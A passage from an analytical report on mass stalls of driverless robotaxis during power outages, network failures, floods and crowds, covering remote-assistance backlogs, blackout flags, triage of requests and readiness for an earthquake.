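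In an anonymous letter to the Commission that May, a Cruise employee claimed that the company lost contact with its cars "with regularity" and that sometimes only a tow truck could recover them. This was one person's allegation, but the June outage makes it more credible.

A larger stall involved Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. At 8:57 pm, police began receiving reports of cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by Reuters (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected.

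Some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reported that passengers were stranded for hours and that videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the cars. Police said nobody was hurt.

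The police blamed a suspected "system failure" but did not say which system. Reuters reported the next day that the cause was still under investigation. A fault in central servers or in software that all the cars share would explain why so many stopped on the same evening, but this is an inference. Chinese authorities then suspended new permits for highly automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

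After the San Francisco blackout, Missy Cummings told Reuters (via Cyprus Mail) that federal regulators should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A second centre would help if the first lost power, but only if it did not depend on the same servers. Neither centre could help a car with no signal, which would need to be able to get out of traffic by itself. Cruise claimed in 2023 that its cars would attempt this if the network failed. The cars in Wuhan evidently did not get out of traffic, at least on the ring roads.

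### Blocked roads and flat batteries

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks. Waymo had time to prepare, and it agreed to restrict where riders could hail its cars and sent an employee to the city's Emergency Operations Center, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). But reports of stalled Waymo cars reached the centre more than two hours before the show began at 9:30 pm. By the end of the show, cars were stuck in travel lanes and the city's shuttle buses could not get through, Mayor Lurie wrote in a letter quoted in KQED's *Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

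Counts of the stranded cars vary. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) gives "dozens", while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) gives around a dozen. The lower figure may cover only cars that someone had to remove, but neither outlet explains how it counted. KQED reported more than 30 in the show's only parking area.

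Waymo said that extreme congestion had disrupted its operations and caused some cars to run out of battery power, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). Congestion was probably only part of the cause. The Jaguar I-Pace, a model Waymo uses, has a battery of about 90 kilowatt-hours. If we assume for illustration that the computers, sensors and air conditioning of a stationary car draw 3 kilowatts, three hours in a jam would use 9 kilowatt-hours, or a tenth of a full charge. The cars that ran out of power had therefore probably entered the jam with little charge left or been in traffic for much longer than three hours. A car that is running low can normally drive to a depot, but the jam would have blocked its way.

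Once its battery is flat, the car cannot move even if an agent advises it or a gap opens in the traffic. It has to wait for a tow truck, and on 4 July the tow trucks could not get through either.

It is harder to say who caused the jam. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Uber accused Waymo, in a letter to the city, of creating many of the obstructions, but Uber runs a competing service. Waymo accepted that its cars had contributed to congestion in the Presidio, the area around the southern end of the Golden Gate Bridge, and said there were several causes. A crowd that size would have jammed the roads even without robotaxis. But Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that Waymo cars sometimes travel in a long line, and that when the first can't determine how to proceed, those behind it become "paperweights". If that happened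 on 4 July, a single car's failure could have turned slow traffic into a blockage.

Heavy rain flooded some of San Francisco's streets on 18 November 2026 and blocked the path of Waymo's cars. One car stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk and drivers had to go around it, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026). Another stood in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside. Waymo then paused its service in the city, citing the weather. According to a post on X, the pause began at about 11 am, after roughly two inches of rain. Engadget did not report how many cars stopped, and Waymo had not yet replied to its questions.

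In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. Stopping is better than driving into deep water, and a remote agent may not be able to judge the depth through a camera. The recall may have made the software more cautious, which could explain some of the stops in November, but nobody has shown that it did. Pausing service keeps more cars from setting out into the flood but doesn't move those already stuck in it.

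### Who moves the cars, and how long it takes

When a car can't drive away by itself, someone has to go and get it. San Francisco's firefighters often find the car before the company's crew does. According to SFMTA, the firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If the company's staff can't reposition the car remotely, they may release control to a firefighter, who drives it out of the way.

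Every step after the hand signals requires reaching the company, so a lost connection can stop the firefighters as well as the agents from intervening. Near the Outside Lands festival in 2023, a police officer drove one stalled Cruise car out of the way but could not get control of the others, and the city closed the street, according to Fortune. Police in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo car to make it call for support, according to records that GSMinfo summarizes.

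The table compares what is known about removals in the mass stalls.

| Event | Reported time to clear the cars | Who moved them |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 28 June 2022 | About two hours at one junction (eyewitness) | Cruise staff, on site and remotely |
| Cruise, 11 August 2023 | About 15 minutes in North Beach (Cruise) | The cars drove on; field staff moved several near the festival |
| Waymo, 20 December 2025 | No figure published | Field crews and tow trucks; first responders in at least four cases |
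| Waymo, 4 July 2026 | Two hours (city letter); three to four hours for some cars (CBS News) | Waymo's crews, tow trucks and the fire department |

The two-hour figure for 4 July is probably the best of these, because it comes from a letter by the city's emergency management department. The letter describes cars with dead batteries that tow trucks could not reach. The longer estimate appears in CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, which attributes it to city officials and transport campaigners. Trock (2026) likewise wrote in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo's employees and local authorities, particularly the fire department, took several hours to clear the cars.

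These times are much longer than Cummings's 20-minute average, which seems to cover ordinary days, when a crew can drive straight to the car. In a mass stall, the crew has to drive through the traffic jam that the stalled cars are part of.

Field crews can develop a backlog just as remote agents do, and each job takes them far longer. SFCTA (2026) counted at least 63 manual retrievals on 20 December. If ten crews had shared them and each car had taken 45 minutes, including the drive there, the work would have lasted almost five hours. Both assumptions are invented, but the result is consistent with what tow truck operators told Axios, that they were towing Waymo cars for hours before service resumed on Sunday.

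City staff also do some of this work on ordinary days. According to GSMinfo's summary, San Francisco's bus drivers have recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo cars, and the emergency management department logs dozens of incidents a month. Maxwell reports that city officials told CNN police officers are frequently called to help stalled robotaxis. Waymo told CNN that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That may well be true, but if a company relies on police and firefighters to move its cars, they will be busy with other work in a disaster.

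### An earthquake, step by step

No large driverless fleet appears to have been through a major earthquake, so we can only infer what would happen from smaller failures. The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake cut power to much of San Francisco, started fires in the Marina district and brought down part of the Bay Bridge. SFMTA told the Commission that fires from gas leaks and the loss of important roads are foreseeable in the next big earthquake.

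The traffic signals would probably go out first, perhaps within seconds and over a much larger area than in December. Nobody outside the companies knows how their software would react to the shaking, but many cars would probably stop. Those that kept going would soon reach dark signals, and some would request confirmation. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. The cars have to receive that information, so this fix for the December backlog may depend on a working mobile network.

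Cell service would degrade within minutes because some cell sites would be damaged and almost everyone in the city would be trying to call or text at the same time. More sites would shut down over the following hours as their batteries ran out. Agents in Arizona and the Philippines could still work, but they might be able to reach only some of the cars. In December, Waymo ordered its fleet to park, and the cars pulled over and then returned to depots in stages, according to Future Transport-News. Waymo could give the same order again, but cars without a connection would not receive it.

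Rubble, broken pavement and fallen wires would block streets that the cars' maps show as open. A car that recognizes an obstacle can stop or turn around. But Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times, in the article that The Star republished, that the cars often fail to recognize that they are in trouble and so never ask for help. If he is right, some cars might drive into danger, such as across a damaged overpass, and no agent would learn of it in time.

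Fires and evacuation would make a stopped car much more harmful. Fire engines would need particular streets, and the city would have to send emergency geofences for many places at once. People would leave on foot and by car, as they did on 4 July, but without advance planning and with the traffic signals out. Each blocked lane on an evacuation route would hold up far more people than on a normal evening. Passengers would also have to decide whether to leave their robotaxis, possibly without being able to reach anyone at the company.

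Removing the cars would be the slowest part. Tow trucks and field crews would face blocked roads, and the firefighters who moved cars in December would be busy rescuing people. If ten crews had to remove 40 cars (both numbers are invented) and each car took a crew two hours, as on 4 July, the work would take eight hours. Other cars would run low on charge while they waited, and depots without power could not recharge them.

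The outcome could be less severe than this. Waymo's fleet of about 1,000 robotaxis is a small share of the vehicles in San Francisco, and people would abandon ordinary cars too. A robotaxi stranded on a street already closed by rubble would do little extra harm. Many robotaxis might also park before the worst congestion, especially if the earthquake struck at night, when there is less traffic.

SFMTA wants companies to plan for moving their cars quickly away from emergency vehicles and evacuation routes. To do that after an earthquake, a company would need a connection to the car, enough battery charge and an open road, and the earthquake could leave it without any of them. An earthquake would also come without the warning Waymo had on 20 December, when about five hours passed between the first traffic signals going dark and the surge in confirmation requests. That was long enough to park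 the fleet while traffic was still moving on most streets.

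## How can a vehicle cross dark intersections with fewer requests?

A driverless car needs less help at dark intersections if its software already has information that the power is out. Waymo told the Commission in January 2026 that it can now mark a region as blacked out. This flag gives cars there more context, so they send fewer requests about dead signals. Waymo had announced the change three days after the San Francisco outage, writing that the extra information would let its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". It has not explained who or what sets the flag, how large a region it covers or when it expires.

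### Why a blackout flag could work

As an earlier example showed, a signal with no visible lamp is much more likely to be dark during a blackout than on an ordinary day. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how this probability depends on the share of signals that are dark. It multiplies the odds, before the car looks, that the signal is dark (the prior odds) by the strength of the camera evidence. Suppose the cameras find no lit lamp, and that this happens 100 times as often at a dark signal as at a working one.

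If one signal in 1,000 is dark, the prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 100 gives odds of 100 to 999, which is a probability of about 9%. The table gives the results for larger shares of dark signals, up to the 90% that a flag might indicate.

| Share of signals in the area that are dark (illustrative) | Chance that a signal with no visible lamp is dark | Chance that it is working |
|---|---|---|
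| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 10 in 11 |
| 10% | 92% | 1 in 12 |
| 50% | 99% | 1 in 101 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 in 901 |

Suppose the software sends a request whenever its confidence is below 99%. With the same cameras and threshold, the car sends a request on an ordinary day but crosses without one in the outage. A company could also cut requests by lowering the threshold to 90%, but its cars would then cross more often at signals they had misread. "More decisively" could describe either change. Waymo has not published its threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether its cars now have more information, a lower threshold, or both.

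The flag only indicates whether the signal is dead. The car still has to find a safe gap, predict whether the driver on the left will stop, and notice a pedestrian on an unlit street. Waymo claimed a reduction only in requests about dead signals, so its cars may still send requests about blocked lanes or police officers. If an outage causes heavy congestion, these could be a large share of all requests.

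### Late, wrong and missing flags

A flag that arrives 20 minutes after the power fails may come too late to prevent a backlog. It could still help clear the backlog if cars already waiting for an agent then recheck whether they need one. If the software applies the flag only at the next intersection, those cars will keep waiting.

A flag that covers too large an area can instead make the software overconfident. If power has failed in one neighbourhood but the flag covers the whole city, perhaps 10% of the signals in the flagged area are dark. Software that assumed 90% would calculate 99.9% confidence that a signal was dark and cross, even though one in 12 of the signals that looked dark to it were working. At those signals, the car could pull out in front of cross traffic that had a green light.

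Such mistakes would be fairly rare per crossing. In the same example, the cameras miss a working light once in 100 approaches, so the car would mistake a working signal for a dark one about nine times in 1,000 approaches in the area. But without the flag, the car would have sent a request in each of those cases.

The same error develops over time as power returns to some streets before others. A flag left on through the night of 20 December would have been right for the San Francisco streets still without power but wrong for most others. Signals may also come back flashing red, or work in one direction before the other.

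A lit traffic signal should always override the flag, and the flag should expire unless someone renews it. Each working signal that a car passes should lower the software's estimate of how many nearby signals are dark. A utility's map of the affected circuits could help draw the boundary, though a traffic signal may not share a circuit with the houses beside it.

None of this helps a car that has lost its network connection and never receives the flag.

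### Detecting an outage on board

A car could also infer an outage from its own observations, without a network connection. Low sun or a passing lorry could hide the lamps of one signal, but is much less likely to hide those of several signals in a row.

Again for illustration, assume a car has a one in 10,000 chance of being in an outage when it sets off. During an outage, 90% of signals are dark, compared with one in 1,000 at other times. The cameras miss a working light on one in 100 approaches. After the car meets one signal with no visible lamp, the chance that it is in an outage is still below 1%. After two in a row, the chance is about 40%, and after three, about 98%. At the fourth, the software would have nearly as much reason to treat the signal as dark as it would after receiving a flag.

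This calculation assumes that the three observations are independent, but they may not be. A car driving west at sunset could miss three working signals in a row because the sun is behind all of them, and a dirty lens would have the same effect at any hour. The software could reduce this risk by looking for other evidence of an outage, such as dark street lamps and shop windows. If the cameras can detect the brake lights of the vehicle ahead but no traffic light, glare is a less likely explanation.

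The reduction in requests would also come late. On 20 December, Waymo cars in the affected area crossed about eight dark signals each on average. If every crossing had prompted a request, the cars would have sent 7,000 in total. Stopping requests after each car's first three dark signals would have cut that to at most about 2,500. But in a sudden outage, most cars would reach their first three dark signals at around the same time, so the surge would end sooner but its first peak would be almost as high.

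### Sharing one car's answer with the others

If cars share what they find, the fleet can recognize an outage sooner than any one car could. Three cars that have each encountered one dark signal in the same district have as much evidence between them as one car that has encountered three. Their combined evidence is probably better, because the cars have different cameras and may be facing different ways.

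Vehicles could also share an agent's answers. If 20 robotaxis an hour reached a dark intersection and an agent's confirmation stayed valid for half an hour, one request could serve about ten cars. The number of requests would depend mainly on how many signals were dark and how often the answers expired, so the agents' work would no longer grow in proportion to the fleet.

Sharing findings between cars can also spread mistakes. The agent's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin went to only one car. If the company's system had shared it, every Waymo car that came down the street in the next few minutes could have passed the bus too. An operator could limit this risk by waiting for matching reports from two cars on different streets before sharing a finding, and by cancelling the finding as soon as any car detects a lit lamp.

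A confirmation is suitable for sharing between cars only if it stays true for a while. A power outage at an intersection may last for hours, but a judgment that it is safe to go may be wrong two seconds later. Waymo has not said whether its cars reuse one another's confirmations.

Companies already share lessons across their fleets, but more slowly. Motional explained in a letter published by Senator Markey's office that paths reviewed by its agents can become training data, so all its vehicles need less help over time. That could make the software better at handling dark signals in general, but it wouldn't alert a car to a particular signal that failed ten minutes ago.

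### Deciding before entering the intersection

A car can avoid some of the delay by sending its request before it reaches the intersection. At 25 mph, it covers 100 metres in about nine seconds. Waymo's agents normally reply within seconds, so an agent might answer a request sent from that distance by the time the car reaches the stop line, where it would have to stop anyway.

A traffic light is harder to see from 100 metres than from 30, so software that asks early would send requests about some signals that it could have identified by itself a few seconds later. These extra requests hardly matter on a quiet day, but during a surge they would take up agents' time. The software might therefore do better to ask early only when replies are quick.

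A car should enter a dark intersection only if it can finish crossing without help, which requires a long enough gap in traffic and enough room on the far side. If it stops in the middle, it can block both streets. Videos described by Mass Transit showed Waymo cars stranded in the middle of four-way intersections on 20 December.

Planning software for automated vehicles often works in a similar way while the car is moving. Alongside the intended path, it keeps a fallback path that ends in a safe stop, and it updates both many times a second. If the intended path becomes unsafe or the software can't find a new one, the car follows the fallback. At a dark intersection, a good fallback ends behind the stop line or beyond the far crosswalk. If another driver goes through without stopping while the automated car is halfway across, the automated car should brake to avoid a crash, then clear the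 intersection before sending a request for remote advice.

A car that must wait for space at the exit before entering the intersection could wait a long time in heavy traffic, since human drivers will often fill that space first. But while it waits behind the stop line, it blocks only its own lane.

### A time limit for unanswered requests

If nobody answers a request, Aurora's trucks already default to what Interiano describes as a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. According to Motional's letter, if the link fails while an agent is helping, the vehicle moves to "a safe position" or stays in one. If staff can't resolve the problem remotely, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition and Motional may send someone out. These rules protect the people in the vehicle, but they could leave it in a traffic lane if the software judged that position to be safe.

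If a car on city streets is waiting at a dark signal for confirmation, it could, after a set time, cross without it, turn right, or look for somewhere to park. The best choice depends on why it requested confirmation. If it couldn't determine whether the signal was dark, traffic during the wait should have provided some evidence. A working signal usually completes a full cycle within a couple of minutes, with a line of vehicles crossing on green and then stopping together. At a dark signal, drivers would more likely stop one by one. If the car requested confirmation because a person was standing in the road and waving, waiting may not have made the situation clearer, and crossing would be a poor default.

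In the earlier example fleet of 800 cars and 20 agents, where each car sent a request after every ten minutes of driving, only about 200 cars were moving when there was no limit on waiting. If each car withdrew its request and moved on when no agent had picked it up within two minutes, about 650 would be moving, but about seven in ten requests would go unanswered. The fleet would then operate mostly without human confirmation, so the cars' default behavior would have to be safe enough for routine use.

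A default that suits one car can fail when hundreds use it. If every robotaxi on an avenue turns right after waiting two minutes, the side streets may fill up. The software could vary the time limit or choose between several defaults, but it would need data on what the other cars were doing.

### Leaving the traffic lane

A car can wait at the kerb for 20 minutes without holding up a fire engine. Pulling over doesn't reduce the number of requests, but it greatly reduces the harm from a slow answer. It also doesn't need a network connection, since the ADS can look for a space by itself.

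CBS News reported that Waymo's cars lost contact with the company when the 5G network failed on 20 December, and that most of them pulled over and parked, while 63 stopped in intersections to wait for human commands. The figure of 63 looks like a misreading of the city's count of manual retrievals, which may include cars that had correctly parked out of the way. The claim about 5G is also unproven.

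William Riggs, who had defended Waymo after the blackout, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without cellular service, but that regulators had required a 5G connection. He is probably right that the cars could have pulled over. But the rule can't fully explain why they didn't, because requiring a connection doesn't oblige a car to stay in its lane when the connection fails.

The harder problem is finding a space. Parked cars occupy most kerbs in San Francisco, and a car at the front of a line can't reverse if someone has stopped behind it. A designer could let the car use a bus stop, a loading zone or the mouth of a driveway in an emergency. This would annoy some people, but less than a blocked intersection would. The car should also start looking before it reaches the line, because once other drivers have closed in behind it, it can't reverse to an empty space 30 metres back.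 During the Fourth of July jam, even cars that had time to wait for an opening could not get out.

### Routing around dark streets

A car can make fewer requests by avoiding dark signals. With a list of affected intersections, the route planner could heavily penalize each one and choose streets with working signals or ordinary stop signs. Where it couldn't avoid a dark signal, it could favor a right turn, which crosses fewer streams of traffic than going straight or turning left.

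Keeping vehicles out of the blackout area works best when the outage is small. The blackout of 20 December covered so much of San Francisco that many passengers were probably already inside it or wanted to go there. Detours could also crowd the robotaxis onto the same few streets. Cars already inside a blackout have to cross some dark intersections to leave, so ordering them out can temporarily increase the number of crossings.

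Two of Waymo's recalls suggest that it is hard to keep cars away from a hazard. After one of its cars drove into floodwater, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as a temporary remedy, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). All the affected vehicles had the update by 20 April 2026. On 18 November, Waymo tracked a storm in advance and reduced its Bay Area fleet before pausing the service, but one car still blocked traffic at the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole Streets and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*.

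The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents of Waymo cars entering such lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company limited where its software could operate, to keep cars away from these closures. Three more cars drove into a marked construction zone on 9 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo then added more restrictions and later stopped using freeways.

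In both cases, some cars reached the hazard after the company had tried to keep them away. Neither case involved a power cut, and avoiding a flood differs somewhat from avoiding a dead signal, but a blackout could also spread from block to block faster than a company can update its list of closed intersections. Banning a whole category of road, as Waymo did with freeways, is easier, but a robotaxi service can't avoid every street with traffic lights.

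### When an officer directs traffic

A blackout flag might make a car more likely to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, even where a police officer is directing traffic and that rule no longer applies.

A crash on 8 May 2026 shows how this can go wrong. One of the officers directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarizes the company's filing, the car stopped correctly. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

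The software had interpreted the gesture correctly but stopped following it when the officer disappeared from view. Waymo told regulators that this was the only collision it had linked to the fault, according to Tiền Phong. It isn't clear whether the car sent a request before it moved. The accounts don't mention a power cut, and officers also direct traffic at large events, so the collision may not have happened during an outage.

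Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall, number 26E087, on 19 November, together with the one for closed freeway lanes (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The filing came 11 months after police directed traffic by hand in the San Francisco blackout. Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the company's entire fleet.

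The obvious remedy is for the software to remember a stop command until the officer gives a new one. The software also needs to decide when a command has lapsed, because the officer may leave while a bus is in the way, or the power may come back, and a car that held the command indefinitely would be stuck. A confirmation check seems well suited to this decision. An agent who can rewind the video might see the officer walk away, and few cars would need a check at any one time.

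Other cases are less clear. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer sends it towards a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. During a blackout, a passer-by may well direct traffic, and human drivers usually follow their directions. A car that ignores everyone without a uniform may block an intersection where a volunteer has got traffic moving, but if it obeys anyone who waves, a prankster could send it into cross traffic.

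Police in Austin have also reported that Waymo cars drove into areas officers had closed and failed to recognize funeral processions, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*. A blackout flag would not fix either problem, because both depend on what people at the scene are doing.

### Would fewer checks mean more wrong crossings?

The argument for keeping the checks is that they exist for moments when the software is unsure. Missy Cummings told Reuters, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail, that the whole point of remote operations is for people to be there when the system doesn't respond as it should. On this view, a company that removes checks because its agents are busy removes them when the streets are most confusing.

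Waymo's trouble with school buses gives this worry some support. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus, or were stopping, and then moved off before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or folded in its stop arm. It also mentions that Waymo designed its software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. That feature may have contributed to the cars moving too soon. A change that makes cars more decisive at dark signals could have a similar side effect.

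The usual reply is that waiting does harm too. On 20 December, stopped Waymo cars got in the way of an ambulance and two fire responses. Riggs told CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer. We can't tell from the blackout whether he is right, because nobody has published how often the cars made mistakes when they crossed without help, or how often agents prevented one.

Both sides have a point, because some checks are more useful than others. When nearly every signal in a district is dark, a request to confirm that one of them is dark takes up an agent's time and is unlikely to change the outcome, but a request about a half-hidden police officer could prevent a crash. A company that used the flag to remove the first kind of request and kept agents free for the second could reduce both the waiting and the wrong crossings. If it instead told its cars to tolerate more doubt,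 it would reduce the waiting but cause more wrong crossings, which might still be worthwhile when the expected wait is long.

Waymo has not published results from a signal outage since it introduced the flag, so it is unknown whether the update has worked. The mass stalls of 4 July and 18 November 2026 did not test it, because crowds blocked the streets in one and water in the other. Waymo's school-bus software update is a reason for caution. According to The Straits Times, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether that update had failed, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed it. Fewer requests during the next blackout would not show that the outage update works unless Waymo also reported how many of its cars crossed when they should have waited.

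## How can operators and cities prepare for a surge?

Even with better software, some driverless cars will still ask for help in the next large outage. Robotaxi companies need a plan for when requests arrive faster than their agents can answer them. Cities can help by keeping traffic signals lit and telling companies which ones have failed. The table lists the main measures a company can take and what Waymo has said about each.

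| Measure | Effect on the backlog | Waymo's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on a rise in dark-signal requests | None directly, but the response starts sooner | In place by January 2026 |
| Reserve agents | More answers per minute | Gave no date for extra capacity |
| One answer for all cars at an intersection | Fewer requests | No public statement |
| Triage | Same total work, but the worst stops end first | Says it has worked on a system |
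| Fewer cars in service | Fewer requests and fewer stopped cars | Has paused service, sometimes in advance |

### Raising the alarm early enough

Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that a sudden increase in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert so that staff can respond sooner. Saving even a few minutes can matter, because in the earlier example of 800 cars and 20 agents, half the cars had stopped within about 11 minutes.

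A company has to set the alert's threshold low enough to catch an outage early but high enough to avoid frequent false alarms, which staff would learn to ignore. Suppose the fleet normally sends one dark-signal request every 15 minutes. An alert set at six requests in any ten-minute period would go off by chance about once in 20 days. If an outage produced one request a minute, the alert would go off after about six minutes.

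An alert of this kind can't go off until cars start sending requests. On 20 December 2025, requests surged at about 5 pm and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55, so the alert could have given at most about 55 minutes' warning. Waymo's cars had been meeting dark signals since noon, and just before 3 pm PG&E's website showed about 30% of San Francisco without power, according to CBS News' *Major outage leaves more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco without power* (2025). An alert that counted dark signals instead of requests might have gone off hours sooner.

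Even with an alert, Waymo might not have acted. It already knew about the outage that afternoon and kept operating, partly because it trusted PG&E's forecasts of when the power would return. An alert probably needs to come with a default action, such as stopping new rides in the affected area unless the manager on duty has a reason not to. Waymo has incident managers on duty at all hours and more than 100 specialists it can call on, but it hasn't published what they must do when the alert goes off.

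### How many reserve agents would it take?

If the 800 cars send 80 requests a minute and each takes an agent one minute, the company needs more than 80 agents. With exactly 80 it would have no slack, and the backlog would grow with every chance fluctuation. With 85, the Erlang C formula gives an average wait of about six seconds. (The earlier figure of 73 agents was lower because it allowed for cars that send no new requests while they wait.)

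The example team has 20 agents, so it would need 65 more. Keeping those 65 on duty around the clock would take about 570,000 staff hours a year. At a hypothetical $25 an hour, that would cost about $14 million a year, and the extra agents would be idle most of the time.

An on-call reserve would be much cheaper and still worth having, even though it would arrive late. If the 65 extra agents logged in half an hour after the outage began, about 570 cars would already have stopped. The enlarged team would then clear the backlog in about 15 minutes. Without the reserve, the number of stopped cars would level off at about 600 and stay there until the power returned or the company took cars off the road.

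The reserve could consist of supervisors, trainers and office staff certified only to handle dark signals. They would need regular practice, because a hurried answer from someone out of practice could send a car across an intersection at the wrong moment.

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the city's March 2026 hearing on the blackout, said Waymo should "be able to flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies", according to The Voice of San Francisco. SFCTA noted in its summary that Waymo's representatives declined to say when they would increase capacity.

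### One answer for a whole intersection

Agents can also do the same job with far fewer answers if each answer applies to all the company's cars. If an outage darkens 200 intersections and an agent confirms the state of each one every ten minutes, that takes 20 answers a minute, however large the fleet is.

| Method (illustrative) | Answers a minute, 800 cars | Answers a minute, 1,600 cars |
|---|---|---|
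| Each car asks for itself | 80 | 160 |
| One answer per intersection, every 10 minutes | 20 | 20 |
| One answer per approach, every 10 minutes | 80 | 80 |

If each answer takes one minute, the company needs slightly more agents than the number in each cell. For 20 answers a minute, 25 agents would keep the average wait under three seconds. That is 60 fewer than the 85 in the previous example.

The company could reduce the agents' work a little more by confirming an intersection only when a car asks and the last answer has expired. If 800 cars send a total of 80 requests a minute across 200 intersections, each intersection gets a request every two and a half minutes on average. Agents would then confirm each intersection about every 12.5 minutes, for a total of 16 answers a minute. The original team of 20 could handle that, with an average wait of about four seconds.

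This works only for questions that cars can share. If a quarter of the 80 requests a minute concerned police officers or blocked lanes, those 20 alone would occupy the whole team.

The last row of the table shows another limit on sharing confirmations. An agent looking through one car's cameras sees the intersection from one side, and the lights facing the cross street may still be working. If each of four approaches needs its own confirmation, there are 800 approaches to check, so sharing doesn't reduce the number of checks for a fleet of 800 cars unless agents skip unused approaches. When several cars are at an intersection, an agent could avoid separate checks by looking through their cameras at once.

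A shared answer becomes unsafe when the scene changes after the agent has looked. Power may return to one street, an officer may step into the road, or two cars may crash in the intersection. Suppose such a change happens at each dark intersection once every five hours on average. If answers expire after ten minutes, a car typically uses one that is about five minutes old, and about 1.7% of the answers in use are out of date. Extending the limit to 30 minutes cuts the work to fewer than seven answers a minute but raises the outdated share to about 5%.

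An expiry time is therefore a weak safeguard on its own. The company should also cancel a shared answer as soon as any car detects a lit lamp, a person directing traffic, new cones or an emergency vehicle. A car that detects something different from what the agent saw should send its own request.

### Which car should get an answer first?

When a backlog does form, the order of answers matters more than it does on a quiet day. A sensible order would be:

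1. Cars blocking an emergency vehicle, or with a rider who has a medical emergency.
2. Cars inside an intersection, which can block two streets.
3. Cars in a traffic lane, which mostly hold up the drivers behind them.
4. Parked cars, which can wait.

Triage doesn't shorten the average wait, since agents answer the same number of requests, but it can greatly shorten the wait for the few most urgent ones. In the example fleet, a request takes about 30 minutes to clear if agents answer in the order received. With 20 agents who each spend a minute on a request, one becomes free about every three seconds, so an urgent request at the front of the line would clear in about a minute. If one request in 20 were urgent, the average for the others would rise from 30 minutes to only about 31 and a half.

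The company first has to know which requests are urgent. A car can detect a siren behind it, but it may not know that a fire engine three streets away needs to get past. Dispatchers know this, which is one reason a slow emergency hotline undermines triage.

It is harder to decide which requests to answer first when robotaxis block one another. Suppose three are lined up at a dark traffic signal with an ambulance behind the third. The third car may have sent its request first, and it is the one the dispatcher reports. But answering that request first doesn't help, because the car can't move until the two in front have gone. The agent has to release the car at the stop line first, even if its request arrived last and nobody has complained about it.

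Software could record which car each stopped car is waiting behind. It would follow the chain forward to a car with a clear path and give that car the priority of the most urgent vehicle stuck behind it. One agent could then clear the whole line in order. If the chain forms a loop, as it might when cars from four directions have all entered the same intersection, changing the order won't help, so a car has to reverse or a person has to come and move one. The company would also have to use its cameras to work out which ordinary vehicles are in the way, since it knows the exact positions of only its own cars.

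Smith wrote that he had seen, across the industry, inadequate systems for sorting and reassigning remote requests, and that a poor system could create spiralling delays. At the March hearing, Waymo reported work on what SFCTA called "a triage-type of system for prioritizing operational issues". It isn't clear whether the system covers confirmation checks, hotline calls, field crews or all of them.

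### Software that ranks cars by urgency

In *FleetAgent* (2026), Peng, Chen and colleagues at Purdue University and Toyota InfoTech Labs tested a language model that scores how urgently a car needs a person. Each car sends a compact description of the lanes, the nearby vehicles and its own planned path. This message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with about 25 megabytes for camera images, so it would help on a congested mobile network. The model, which runs on a server, then writes a short explanation for the human agent and scores the plan's urgency from 0 to 10, where 0 means safe and efficient, 5 means safe but inefficient, and 10 means an immediate danger.

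To train and test it, the team took recorded scenes of human driving and paired some with a flawed plan. To make the flawed plans, they sorted real drivers' paths into 15 types, such as turning while slowing down, and gave the car a path of the wrong type for the scene. Another AI model drafted the explanations and scores, and people corrected them.

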